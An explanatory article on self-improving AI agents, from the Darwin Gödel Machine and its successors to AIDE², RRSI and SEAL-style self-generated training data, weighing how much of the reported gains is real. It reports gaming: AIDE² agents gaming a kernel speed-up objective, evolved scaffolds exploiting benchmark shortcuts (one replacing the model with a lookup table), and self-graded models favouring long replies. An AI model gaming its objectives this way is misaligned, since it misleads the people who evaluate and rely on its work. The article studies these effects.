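Edits that suit only one model or one set of tasks should not help with others. Zhang and colleagues tested other base models on the 200 tasks, using the scaffold that had evolved on SWE-bench. o3-mini scored 33.0%, compared with 23.0% in the starting scaffold, and the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 59.5%, compared with 19.0%. The second gain probably reflects the limits of the starting scaffold as much as the quality of the evolved one, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than its predecessor with the starting scaffold's bare tools.

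The Polyglot scaffold, evolved with o3-mini, helped other models much less. It raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) from 32.0% to 33.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 35.6% to 36.8%, or about three tasks out of 225 each. Differences that small could easily be noise, though Zhang and colleagues count them as generalization. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) also scored slightly higher in the starting scaffold than o3-mini did in the evolved one, so changing the model improved the score as much as the entire search did.

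Agents also transferred better from SWE-bench to Polyglot than the reverse. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as high as the agent that evolved there. The agent that evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, up from 20.0%. When the search used only Python tasks from Polyglot, the resulting agent did about as well on the other languages as one whose search had covered them all. The edits were evidently useful beyond the tasks used in the search, at least for the agent that evolved on SWE-bench, the harder benchmark.

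### Choosing agents by their descendants

The DGM's weight formula favours agents with high scores, but a high-scoring agent can produce children that perform poorly. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), which a team at the Saudi university KAUST introduced in 2025, selects each agent by the performance of its clade, which is the agent and all of its descendants. The "Huxley" in the name refers to the biologist Julian Huxley, who used the term "clade".

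For each agent, the program counts the tasks that members of its clade have solved, S, and failed, F. It then draws a random number from Beta(κ(1 + S), κ(1 + F)), a distribution that centres close to the clade's success rate and narrows as results come in. A larger constant κ makes it narrower. The agent with the highest draw produces the next child. This method, called Thompson sampling, usually picks the clade with the best record but sometimes picks one that has had few tests.

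In an invented example, two agents have each attempted 20 tasks and had three working children.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks the agent solved | 12 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Tasks its children solved | 15 of 60 | 36 of 60 |
| Clade total | 27 of 80 | 44 of 80 |
| Weight in the DGM | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Average draw in the HGM | 0.34 | 0.55 |

The DGM would pick A more than twice as often as B, while the HGM would usually pick B.

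The HGM also tests agents one task at a time, concentrating on those with good results, rather than putting every new agent through a fixed batch of tasks. It creates a new agent whenever Nᵃ is at least the number of agents so far, where N is the number of tests to date and a is a setting between 0 and 1. With a = 0.6, for example, 200 tests allow 24 new agents.

*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* reports a theorem from the HGM's creators that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of their clade measure would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. In practice, the HGM only estimates that value from a few descendants. The estimate also mixes the quality of an agent's scaffold with its skill at editing. Children inherit their parent's scaffold, so an agent with good tools will have successful descendants even if it edits poorly and its changes accomplish nothing. The HGM is therefore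 better at finding promising starting points than at finding skilled improvers.

### Giving the improver better evidence

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) keeps the HGM's way of choosing agents but changes what an agent is shown before it edits itself. The DGM and the HGM base each edit on one failed attempt at one task. The Mendel Gödel Machine (MGM) sometimes does the same. It can also show an agent its own attempts at two different tasks, to help it tell a recurring weakness from a one-off mistake, or show it how an agent from another branch handled the same task. This last method, "cross-lineage hybridization", doesn't copy any code, so the agent has to work out what the other one did well and adapt it to its own scaffold.

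Comparing failures can help an agent find the faulty part of its scaffold. Suppose the agent fails two tasks that each depend on six parts of the scaffold, only two of which are shared. If both failures have a common cause, the agent has to check only the two shared parts instead of all six that the first task depends on. Liu and colleagues prove a version of this and confirm in simulations that better diagnosis speeds up the search. However, the proof assumes that the comparisons are sound, and two failures can easily have different causes.

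In the experiments, the HGM and the MGM each had 200 task evaluations and 24 edits. Both started from the same agent, built on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model. The 60-task sets are the ones the DGM used.

| Test | Starting agent | HGM | MGM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| Polyglot, 60-task set | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro, after the search on Polyglot | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
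| SWE-bench Multilingual, after the search on Polyglot | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified, model changed to DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 50.0% | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, model changed to DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.0% | 70.0% | 75.0% |

The MGM leads in every row, including the two benchmarks not used in the search, but the size of its lead is less certain. On SWE-bench Verified, the difference between 73.3% and 78.3% is three tasks out of 60, well within the variation expected between runs. The Polyglot lead is about nine tasks, which is harder to attribute to chance.

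Without hybridization, the MGM scored 74.6% on Polyglot, below the HGM's 77.9%, even though this version of the MGM could still compare an agent's attempts at different tasks and the HGM could not. Either such comparisons don't help by themselves, or results vary by several points from one run to the next. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that expense limited how often they could repeat the experiments.

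The starting agent, a newer base model in an unevolved scaffold, scored 68.3%, which is higher than the DGM's score after two weeks of self-modification, although the two experiments used different starting agents and numbers of tasks. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, lists a gain from 70.6% to 75.4% on SWE-bench Verified for Live-SWE-agent, which writes new tools for itself while it works on a task. With a strong model, a better scaffold has less room to help on this benchmark, but the 42-point gain on Polyglot shows that it can still help a lot elsewhere.

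Another concern is that researchers keep reusing the same tasks. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) uses the DGM's 25 Django and 25 Sphinx tasks. When researchers compare successive methods on the same 50 problems, the methods they publish may come to suit those problems, as an agent does within a single run.

### Better coding and better self-editing

Both successors change the search around the agent, but neither removes a limit that the DGM's lead author and colleagues later described in *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026). The step that tells the DGM what to improve is handwritten and fixed. An agent can rewrite its tools and workflow, but not the diagnosis prompt or the code that sends it to o1. The prompt also contains a good deal of the researchers' engineering advice, such as building tools that work with any repository and avoiding loops that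 could run forever. The DGM can therefore get better at carrying out changes but not at choosing them, because the researchers' prompt and o1 make that choice and stay the same.

Even that part improves only if better coding also means better self-editing. The original DGM paper states this as a key assumption. It is a reasonable one because the system presents self-improvement in almost the same form as a SWE-bench task, with an issue to read, a repository to search and a patch to write. Some of the edits clearly help with both. For example, an agent that can replace one string in a file no longer has to rewrite the whole file, whether it is working on Django or on its own code.

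Some edits help an agent solve benchmark tasks but don't help it improve its own code. In the Polyglot run, for example, the best agent acquired code for reading test results in JavaScript and Rust, but its own code is in Python. The selection rule uses only the benchmark score, so it rewards such an edit as much as one that also makes the agent better at improving itself. The HGM's design starts from a similar observation, that agents with high scores don't always have the most potential for further improvement.

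The DGM's higher rate of working children is some evidence that the two skills overlap, since an agent that breaks its own code less often is a better editor in at least one respect. But a child counts as working if it runs and can edit files, which doesn't require it to be any better than its parent. The version with no archive also edited itself, and 32.5% of its children worked, the same as with the fixed improver.

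The assumption is much less plausible outside programming. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues point out that an agent whose task is to write poetry wouldn't necessarily get better at changing its own code by becoming a better poet. They try to get around this in their own system by making the improvement procedure editable too.

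## Controlled tests of scaffold gains on new tasks and at equal compute

When an agent rewrites its own scaffold, as the DGM does, some of the gain in its score may come from selection and extra computation rather than from a better scaffold. In 2026 several teams tried to remove one or both of these effects. The remaining gain was usually smaller than the original, and in some experiments there was none.

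### How a worthless loop accepts improvements

Chen, Zhu and Zheng's figure of 4.2 accepted changes from 99 worthless proposals takes four steps to derive.

1. All the agents have the same true ability, so each score is that ability plus a random error.
2. The loop accepts the first proposal if it outscores the starting agent. Either of two random scores is equally likely to be the higher, so the chance is 1/2.
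3. The loop accepts the second proposal only if it beats both earlier scores. Each of the three is equally likely to be the highest, so the chance is 1/3.
4. By the same argument, the chance is 1/4 for the third proposal and so on down to 1/100 for the last.

The expected number of acceptances is the sum of these chances:

1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

This sum doesn't depend on the size of the errors, so a very precise test would produce as many false acceptances as a crude one. The loop accepts any measured improvement, however small, and precision only affects how far the reported score climbs. False acceptances increase slowly with the number of proposals. On average, 25 worthless proposals yield 2.9 acceptances, and 1,000 yield 6.5. Single runs vary a good deal. With 99 worthless proposals, the chance of accepting seven or more is about 11%.

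If the errors were perfectly correlated instead of independent, the loop would accept nothing. Requiring a minimum margin would also change the count. A team can measure the effect in its own system by running the loop with shuffled scores, since any progress in that run must be spurious.

### AIDE² and its private grades

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, from the company Weco AI, describes a system called AIDE² and controls for extra computation and partly for selection. AIDE² uses two loops, one inside the other, to improve a research agent, a program that repeatedly edits code to raise a measurable score, such as the accuracy of a machine-learning model.

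In the inner loop, the research agent writes code for a task, sees a public score and writes another version, until it has spent a fixed sum of money on model output and running the code. It then submits one solution. A scoring program grades that solution on data the agent never saw, and averages the grades over all the tasks and several repeats. The tasks include training machine-learning models, solving contest-style programming puzzles, and improving the scaffolds of other agents.

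In the outer loop, a second agent reads the code and grades of earlier research agents and rewrites the best one. The control program keeps the new version if its average grade is the highest so far. Every version has the same budget, so a rewrite can't get a higher grade by making the agent spend more.

The main run lasted 8 days and produced 99 rewrites. Seven of them, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, together raised the best grade from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749 under the same grading. Two other complete runs accepted two and four rewrites.

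The three runs accepted an average of 4.3 rewrites, close to the 4.2 that a worthless loop would accept on average, and a count of seven is within the range of chance. The counts are therefore very weak evidence that AIDE² finds real improvements, but they aren't evidence against it either. Many changes to a working program make it worse, so a loop that does find good rewrites may still accept only a few.

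The timing of the acceptances is more informative. A loop that makes no real improvements would accept most of its changes early, with an expected 2.9 acceptances in the first 25 proposals and 1.3 in the other 74. The main run accepted two in the first 25 and five afterwards. Five or more would come that late by chance only about 1% of the time, but the dividing line was chosen after seeing the data, which makes the result look more unusual than it is. Chance could also explain the whole rise of 0.075 if the noise in the grades had a standard deviation of about 0.03. Weco's researchers acknowledge that both loops add noise and that one falsely accepted rewrite can derail the rest of a run.

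Keeping the grades private stops the research agent from tailoring a solution to the data used to grade it. But the selection effect remains, because the outer loop chooses among rewrites by those same grades, which makes them its development scores.

### AIDE² on other benchmarks

The better evidence comes from four benchmarks that were not used in the run. On these, Weco's researchers compared the starting agent, the version accepted at step 47, the final version from step 85 and the human-engineered agent under the same limits.

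| Benchmark | Work | Tasks | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | Programming-contest optimization | 10 | Step 85 |
| MLE-Bench | Machine-learning competitions | 22 | Step 47 |
| FML-Bench | Research code in machine learning | 18 | Step 85 |
| WeatherBench 2 | A physics-based weather model | 1 | Step 47 |

Both evolved agents beat the starting agent on all four tasks, and the final one also matched or beat the human-engineered agent on each. Some of the largest gains were on the weather task, which is the least similar to anything in the run. In each of three repeats, both evolved agents made the same family of changes to the model's numerical methods, while the starting agent and the human-engineered agent each found comparable changes at most once. This is only one task, but the result is hard to explain by selection.

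This comparison is good evidence that the evolved agents perform better at equal compute. The evidence that gains accumulate across rewrites is weaker, because the last two accepted rewrites raised the private grade but left the agent worse on two of the four benchmarks. The evolved agents all came from the main run, so the comparison doesn't show that another run would do as well.

Some of the rewrites may explain the gain. The starting agent always built on its highest-scoring solution and put the full history of earlier attempts into every prompt. The final agent divided its effort among five strategies, and every five steps it tried a different strategy on its best solution. It also replaced the full history with a short summary, which made its prompts about 7 times shorter on MLE-Bench and about 50 times shorter on ALE-Bench and FML-Bench. Shorter prompts cost less, so the same budget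 can buy more attempts.

The final agent also has a rule that penalizes solutions whose scores look lucky, but when the researchers replayed it on the held-out runs, it never changed which solution the agent picked. Another change repaired a scoring script that had failed a solution on every test case whenever one case crashed. The repair is sensible, but it could have raised the private grade without making the agent better at research.

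The loop could also have favoured agents that are good at gaming their objective. To check, Weco's researchers had each agent speed up kernels, small programs that perform one calculation on a graphics chip. The agent saw only how fast a kernel ran in isolation. The researchers then put the kernels into programs that train real neural networks and measured how much of the speed-up remained.

The starting agent gamed the objective in 21 of 38 cases (55%), the step-47 agent in 15 (39%) and the final agent in 12 (32%). The human-engineered agent did so in 15 (39%). The drop over the run is probably real, but the three-case difference between the final agent and the human-engineered one could easily be chance. Nobody knows which rewrite caused the drop. One candidate is an instruction in the final agent's prompts reminding the model that private data will decide its score.

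### Which agent did the rewriting

In the main run, the human-engineered agent made all 99 rewrites. Each accepted version became the program to edit in the next round, but none of these versions did any editing. The improver was therefore fixed, as in ADAS, and the run was an optimization loop that produced a research agent. Weco calls this recursive self-improvement in one of the looser senses of the phrase.

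Weco's researchers then tried a discovered agent as the rewriter, in what they call an ignition test. They ran the outer loop six times, for 50 steps each, always starting from the step-47 agent. The step-47 agent did the rewriting in three runs, and the human-engineered agent did it in the other three. The two rewriters performed almost equally in this swap test, with average final grades of 0.780 for the discovered agent and 0.782 for the human-engineered one.

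The discovered agent's runs approached their final level after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the others. That might be a real difference in speed, but Weco's researchers call the result inconclusive because scores varied too much across the three runs per rewriter. Both averages are also close to the 0.778 that the main run reached. If these tasks leave little room for improvement above that level, the test could not have revealed a better rewriter.

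### From held-out tasks to other benchmarks

AIDE² used a separate agent as its improver, whereas *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) had each base model improve the scaffold it was running in. (This is a different team from the one behind the DGM.) The model receives a summary of its recurring failures and proposes several small edits. Typical accepted edits were instructions to create the required output file early, or to stop and reconsider after 50 tool messages.

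Each benchmark was split into tasks whose logs the model could learn from and held-out tasks whose logs it was not given. The table shows the percentage of attempts at held-out tasks that succeeded before and after the model learned from the logs. Terminal-Bench tests agents on command-line tasks, and AppWorld tests them on errands that involve several simulated apps.

| Base model | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified | AppWorld |
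|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 40.5 → 61.9 | 34.8 → 40.9 | 45.6 → 55.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 23.8 → 38.1 | 18.2 → 39.4 | 20.0 → 44.4 |
| GLM-5 | 42.9 → 57.1 | 48.5 → 50.0 | 41.1 → 77.8 |

All nine numbers rose, but the selection rule made that likely. The loop accepted an edit only if it lowered neither score and raised at least one, so the held-out tasks helped to choose the edits. Although these tasks are hidden from the model that proposes changes, their scores are development scores, like AIDE²'s private grades.

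The size of a gain is more informative than its direction. GLM-5's rise on SWE-bench Verified is one extra success in 66 attempts, which is too small to distinguish from chance. Its rise of 37 points on 90 AppWorld tasks is far too large to be chance. The initial scaffolds were deliberately minimal, which left many obvious flaws to fix.

A stricter test takes the finished scaffold to a different benchmark. Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*, do this in three fields, with a loop that they designed to resist overfitting. The loop restricts changes in several ways:

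- Each proposal may contain only a limited number of separate edits, and the limit falls as the run goes on.
- A model reads every proposal first and rejects those that mention particular tasks or answers.
- The researchers test the unchanged agent repeatedly to see how much its score varies. The loop then rejects any version that falls below the best score by more than that amount.
- A version that costs more to run has to show a correspondingly larger gain.
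- The loop marks parts of the scaffold that have stopped helping for deletion.

With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the base model, the largest gain was 14.1 points, on the Terminal-Bench tasks that the loop used for its search. The same scaffold gained 2.2 points on SWE-bench Verified, which the loop had never used. With Claude Opus 4.8, the gains were 6.0 and 1.8 points. The largest gain on any outside benchmark was 4.7 points, on a set of office tasks called JobBench, after a search on legal work.

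For the legal search, Xia and colleagues also ran the loop without its restrictions.

| Scaffold | Legal tasks used in the search | New legal tasks | Average of three other benchmarks | Tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 | 1.56 million |
| Evolved without restrictions | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 | 3.80 million |
| Evolved with restrictions | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 | 2.42 million |

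The unrestricted loop looks best on its own tasks but gains almost nothing elsewhere. The two evolved scaffolds perform almost equally on the new legal tasks, even though only one of them transfers to other kinds of task. A held-out test from the same benchmark can therefore miss overfitting to that benchmark's style of task, so the usual held-out result is weaker evidence than it seems.

Language models graded the legal work and at least two of the three other benchmarks, so some of the gain might come from answers that score higher without being better. That can't be the whole explanation, because a scaffold evolved on engineering design tasks gained 4.3 points on a separate design benchmark graded by simulators and other fixed tests.

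Other loops transfer to varying degrees. In *ModularRSI* (2026), a scaffold evolved on tasks related to SWE-bench gained 3.0 points on SWE-bench Verified, and one evolved on terminal tasks gained nearly as much, 2.4 points. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the scaffold evolved on terminal tasks gained 4.9 points and the other gained 1.9. *SelfImprove-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures transfer at five distances from the training conditions and finds that the gains of existing methods are inconsistent across them.

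### A loop that never scores its candidates

Another way to avoid selection effects is to stop selecting by score. The system in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, from November 2026, never runs a candidate on a benchmark task during evolution. In each round the agent reads its own code, lists several limitations and writes a separate fix for each, all starting from the same version of itself. It then compares the fixes, decides which would work well together and writes those into a single new version. A fixed set of checks confirms that the new version runs and can still use its tools, but doesn't measure how good it is.

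On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, the agent's score rose from 60.0% to 85.6%. In the same comparison, the DGM and HGM, which use task scores to guide their search, reached 86.7% and 88.3%, so using the scores added fewer than two solved tasks. The new loop finished 8.8 times faster than the DGM and 3.2 times faster than the HGM. When the researchers removed the basic validity checks, performance collapsed.

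The scores didn't influence the search, so the null-loop calculation doesn't apply, and a gain of about 15 tasks out of 60 is too large to be ordinary variation between runs. The result also suggests that much of what the DGM and HGM find doesn't depend on trial and error. A current model can apparently improve a weak coding agent by reading its code and applying general knowledge of how to build good ones. That makes the gain more believable but may also limit it, since such knowledge will help most with problems that other programmers have already solved. The design also doesn't control for computation, because an agent can write itself a routine for making extra attempts without ever seeing a score.

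### More attempts with the original scaffold

RRSI's evolved scaffold used 55% more tokens per attempt than the original on the legal tasks, and Xia and colleagues acknowledge that this bought part of the gain. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, try to work out how large such a part is. They compare the evolved scaffold with two altered versions. One is the original scaffold with as much computation as the evolved one uses, for instance ten attempts and a majority vote. The other is the evolved scaffold with its benchmark-specific shortcuts disabled. The gain then splits into three parts:

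- Extra computation = original scaffold with more computation − original scaffold
- Overfitting = evolved scaffold − evolved scaffold without shortcuts
- Remainder = evolved scaffold without shortcuts − original scaffold with more computation

For example, a small Qwen model gained 27.1 points on the SWE-bench tasks used for its search. About 6 of those points came from extra computation, 6 from overfitting and 15 from neither. Across the 21 combinations of model, benchmark and method with a statistically significant gain, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain on average and extra computation for 14%, leaving about a third that neither explains.

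In the most extreme case, on simulated household chores, the scaffold for the smallest model grew from 66 lines to 503 and reached a perfect score on the search tasks. But it had become a fixed program with a table of where objects usually are, and it no longer called the model.

The gain that remained after Ding and colleagues disabled shortcuts was clearest on SWE-bench, which gives some support to the DGM's results. But this remainder is an upper limit on the real improvement, because they can only disable the shortcuts they find. For two models, disabling shortcuts removed none of the SWE-bench gain, yet the evolved scaffold did worse than the original on held-out tasks.

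Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, compared scaffold evolution with simpler uses of the same budget. They gave every method five attempts or rounds on each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. The table shows average scores for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini.

| Use of the budget | Without the tasks' tests | With the tasks' tests |
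|---|---|---|
| One attempt with the original scaffold, for reference | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Five independent attempts, keeping the best | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Revising the answer over successive attempts | 69.3 | 76.9 |
| Evolving one scaffold for all the tasks | 67.4 | 69.7 |
| Revising the scaffold separately for each task | 71.8 | 75.5 |

Independent attempts scored highest in both columns. Evolving one scaffold for all the tasks without tests to guide the changes gave a slightly lower average than leaving the scaffold unchanged, mostly because GPT-5.4's score fell from 75.3 to 69.7.

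The right-hand column is somewhat unfair to scaffold evolution. It counts a task as solved if any of five independent attempts passes the tests, but it scores the evolved scaffold on a typical single attempt. If a pass on any of five attempts counts for both, the gap shrinks to 82.0 against 79.0. A team can also run the search once and reuse the scaffold on thousands of tasks, whereas making five attempts takes five times the compute on every task. A comparison on the same tasks can't show this potential advantage.

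Wang and colleagues tested for that advantage by evolving scaffolds on 45 tasks, choosing among them with 10 more and running the winners on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2 both before and after evolution. A test on 34 tasks could easily miss a gain of two or three points, which is about what RRSI achieved on SWE-bench Verified. The search was also short, at five rounds. In *Evo-Bench*, two models produced better scaffolds when researchers extended the search from 10 rounds to 20. Still, if evolution reliably gave gains on new tasks as large as those that studies report on their search tasks, this test should have shown some improvement.

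One explanation is that an agent with a command line and a short prompt can already solve most of the Terminal-Bench tasks its model is capable of solving, so a better scaffold can add little. Wang and colleagues therefore turned to ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the agent has to discover by playing, and gave each method 2,000 actions. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43.3 across 25 games when it kept its scaffold fixed and refined its play, and 77.5 when it could also rewrite its memory, tools and instructions. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 21.1 and 38.2 under the same two conditions. In several cases the agents wrote tools for comparing screens or marking routes, and then got much further in a game. The gains were smaller on five other long games, where each agent had 12 hours. Claude Opus 4.8 gained 6.4 points and GPT-5.4 gained 3.9.

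AIDE²'s research tasks are more like these games than like Terminal-Bench. In both the research tasks and the games, the agent makes many attempts, gets a detailed score each time and has to decide how to use its remaining budget. Those decisions depend heavily on the scaffold, which may be why rewriting it improved results in both cases at equal cost. The games don't show that a rewritten scaffold can be reused, however, because each agent adapted its scaffold to the game it was playing and Wang and colleagues compared results on that same game. A stronger base model can also compensate for not rewriting the scaffold. The developers of the scaffold these runs started from report perfect scores on all 25 puzzle games with Claude Opus 5.

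## Experiments with models that generate their own training data

Rewriting a scaffold doesn't change the base model's weights, which may limit what any scaffold can achieve. Changing the weights takes training data, and researchers have looked for ways to let a model write its own. One motive is the limited supply of human-written text. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) cites a projection that developers will have trained on all public human-written text by 2028. The methods work best when something outside the model, such as reference answers or a program that runs code, determines which data are good. When the model judges the data itself, its scores can rise without its answers becoming more accurate.

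### How SEAL works

SEAL, a system by Zweiger and colleagues, is probably the best-known example. In SEAL, a model writes a "self-edit", which is text for its own fine-tuning, sometimes with settings for the training run. Zweiger told MIT News that the hope is that the model will learn to make the best kind of "study sheet".

An invented training passage might read, "The Halden lighthouse opened in 1871 and burned whale oil until 1923, when engineers fitted an electric lamp." During training, SEAL processes such a passage in five steps.

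1. A control program shows the model the passage and asks for a list of implications. The model might write "The Halden lighthouse burned whale oil for 52 years" and "In 1900 the Halden lighthouse had no electric lamp". This list is the self-edit.
2. A training program fine-tunes a copy of the model on the self-edit. It uses LoRA, a cheap method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones.
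3. The updated copy answers questions without seeing the passage, such as "What did the Halden lighthouse burn in 1900?" OpenAI's GPT-4.1 compares its answers with reference answers that people wrote.
4. The control program does this for five different self-edits, training and testing each one three times to average out luck. It keeps the self-edit that produced the best scores.
5. After 50 passages, the program discards all the updated copies. It then fine-tunes the original model on the 50 winning self-edits, as examples of how to respond to a passage.

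The fifth step is easy to misread. Training doesn't leave the model knowing about the lighthouse. It leaves a model that writes more useful lists, and when a new passage arrives, that model writes a self-edit and a fine-tuning run applies it. In symbols, where SE is the self-edit:

θ′ = FineTune(θ, SE), and the reward is the accuracy of θ′ on the questions

The reward depends on the model's parameters, θ, as well as on the text, because a self-edit that worked well for the old model may not work for the new one. Zweiger and colleagues therefore had to collect new results after every round. They tried more elaborate forms of reinforcement learning but found them unstable, so they trained the model to imitate its successful self-edits instead.

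Evaluating self-edits takes a lot of compute. One round requires 750 fine-tuning runs (50 × 5 × 3), which take about six hours on two H100 chips. Zweiger and colleagues report that evaluating one self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds, whereas many other kinds of reinforcement learning can check an answer by matching text.

### Learning facts

The first experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model, and passages from SQuAD, a set of encyclopedia extracts with questions. Zweiger and colleagues trained SEAL for two rounds and tested it on 200 new passages with 974 questions. The table shows the percentage of questions the model answered correctly without seeing the passage.

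| Training data | One passage at a time | All 200 passages at once |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the untrained model's implications | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| SEAL | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Fine-tuning on the bare passage taught the model almost nothing, while restating it in several ways helped a lot. In the first column, SEAL leads GPT-4.1 by about seven questions out of 974, so the two are effectively tied, which is still impressive against a much stronger model. In the second column, SEAL leads by 4.4 points, and training on GPT-4.1's data gave a lower score than training on the untrained model's own data.

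The reward measures how well a self-edit teaches, so the rise from 39.7 to 47.0 looks like improver gain. But this was not a swap test, because in SEAL the same trained model writes the self-edits and learns from them. It may have become better at learning from self-edits rather than at writing them. Giving its self-edits to the original model would distinguish between these explanations. Zweiger and colleagues mention using separate teacher and student models as a possibility.

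In a check reported in the paper's appendix, Zweiger and colleagues repeated the single-passage experiment with other instructions in place of "produce a list of implications", and the outcome makes the main result look more modest.

| Instruction | Before training | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of implications | 39.7 | 43.7 | 47.0 |
| Long list of implications | 49.3 | 52.4 | 51.8 |
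| Very long list of implications | 45.0 | 51.5 | 52.1 |
| Rewrite the passage in a few ways | 49.4 | 55.3 | 55.6 |
| Rewrite as questions and answers | 37.3 | 42.8 | 48.7 |

Adding the word "long" to the instruction raised the untrained model to 49.3, more than two rounds of reinforcement learning did with the original wording. Much of what SEAL learned in the headline experiment may therefore have been to write more. Training helped with every instruction, and the best result, 55.6, needed both training and a different instruction. But the second round added less than a point with two of the five instructions and slightly lowered the score with a third. Two rounds are too few to estimate r, the ratio of each gain to the one before, but the results for these three instructions look more like leveling off than acceleration.

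The model in SEAL did not choose the instruction either. A follow-up study, *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), let a model write its own template for self-edits, but the rule for turning a self-edit into new weights stayed fixed, as in SEAL.

### Puzzles, forgetting and model size

In the second experiment, the self-edit was a set of choices instead of a text. The tasks came from ARC, a collection of puzzles that show a few coloured grids before and after a transformation, which the solver has to apply to a new grid. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct chose ready-made methods for producing extra examples, such as rotating or resizing the grids. It also chose the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and which parts of the text to train on. A fine-tuning run then followed those choices, and the reward was 1 if the updated model solved the puzzle.

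After training on 11 puzzles, the model wrote five configurations for each of 8 new ones. Of these 40 configurations, 29 (72.5%) led to a correct answer, compared with 8 (20%) before training. The model solved none of the puzzles without fine-tuning and all of them when fine-tuned with a configuration designed by people.

The last figure is 100% because the researchers had picked puzzles that this kind of fine-tuning could solve. The same human-designed configuration worked for every puzzle, so the model may have learned one good setting and repeated it. Automating that choice would be useful, and engineers have long automated the search for training settings.

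SEAL's largest practical problem is forgetting. When Zweiger and colleagues applied self-edits for one passage after another to the same model, accuracy on the earlier passages gradually fell. The model didn't collapse, but the reward didn't discourage it from overwriting old knowledge. Jyothish Pari, one of the two lead authors, told VentureBeat (2025) that reinforcement learning seems to cause less forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning, and suggested combining that finding with SEAL. He also said that larger models adapted better in the revised paper's new experiments. If that trend holds, how much a model can teach itself depends heavily on the quality of the base model, which people supply.

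### Earlier methods and where their feedback came from

SEAL needs questions with reference answers for every training passage. The methods that preceded it differ mainly in what plays that part.

In STaR (2022), a model writes out its reasoning for questions with known answers. The training program keeps the reasoning that ends in the right answer and fine-tunes the model on it. Because the program checks only the answer, it also keeps bad reasoning that reaches the right answer by luck.

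Self-Rewarding Language Models (2024) used no reference answers. The model wrote several replies to each request and graded them itself, and training then made the highly graded replies more likely. Over two rounds, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on a test of general requests rose from 9.9% to 20.4%. However, another language model judged that test, and such judges are known to favour long replies. The average reply more than doubled in length, so some of the gain is doubtful.

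SPIN, also from 2024, trains a model to prefer human-written answers over its own earlier ones. The training stops improving the model once it can no longer tell the two apart, so the quality of the human answers limits how good the model can become.

### Models that set their own exercises

Zweiger and colleagues suggest that a model could write its own test questions while a passage is still in its context. In two systems from 2025, Absolute Zero and R-Zero, the model similarly invents the programming and mathematics exercises it trains on.

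Absolute Zero relies on a Python interpreter. The model writes a short program and an input, such as a program that reverses a list and the input [3, 1, 2]. The interpreter runs the program on the input and returns [2, 1, 3]. The system can then create three kinds of exercise by hiding the output, the input or the program and asking the model to supply it. The interpreter also checks the answers by running code, so a plausible but wrong answer gets no reward.

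The model gets a reward for setting a good exercise as well as for solving one. If it solves an exercise in a share s of its attempts, the reward for having set it is

1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1

The model therefore gets a reward of 0.875 for writing an exercise that it solves once in eight attempts, and 0.125 for one that it solves seven times. It gets nothing for impossible or trivial exercises. As the model improves, old exercises stop earning a reward, so it has to find harder ones. This training raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score on standard coding and mathematics benchmarks by about 10 points, without any human-written exercises. The gain was about 6 points for a 3-billion-parameter model and 13 for a 14-billion-parameter model, in line with Pari's observation about SEAL.

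R-Zero starts with two copies of one model, a challenger that writes mathematics questions and a solver that answers each question several times. It has no interpreter to check the answers, so it uses the solver's most common answer as the reference. The challenger's reward is highest when about half of the solver's answers match that reference, which is supposed to indicate that the question is at the limit of the solver's ability.

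R-Zero looks for questions of useful difficulty, on which only about half of the solver's answers agree, and uses the majority answer as the answer key. At that level of agreement the majority is fairly likely to be wrong, so the search also selects questions with wrong keys. R-Zero reports that the keys' accuracy, as judged by a stronger model, fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third. Benchmark scores still rose over those rounds, by about 6.5 points in mathematics for Qwen3-4B. The solver can evidently learn from a partly wrong answer key, but the loop can't run indefinitely if the keys keep getting worse.

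The table lists what each system left to the model and what checked it.

| System | What the model writes | What decides whether it is good |
|---|---|---|
| STaR | Reasoning for given questions | Reference answers |
| Self-Rewarding Language Models | Answers and grades | The model's own grades |
| SPIN | Answers to compare with human ones | Human-written answers |
| SEAL | Study notes or training settings | Tests with reference answers |
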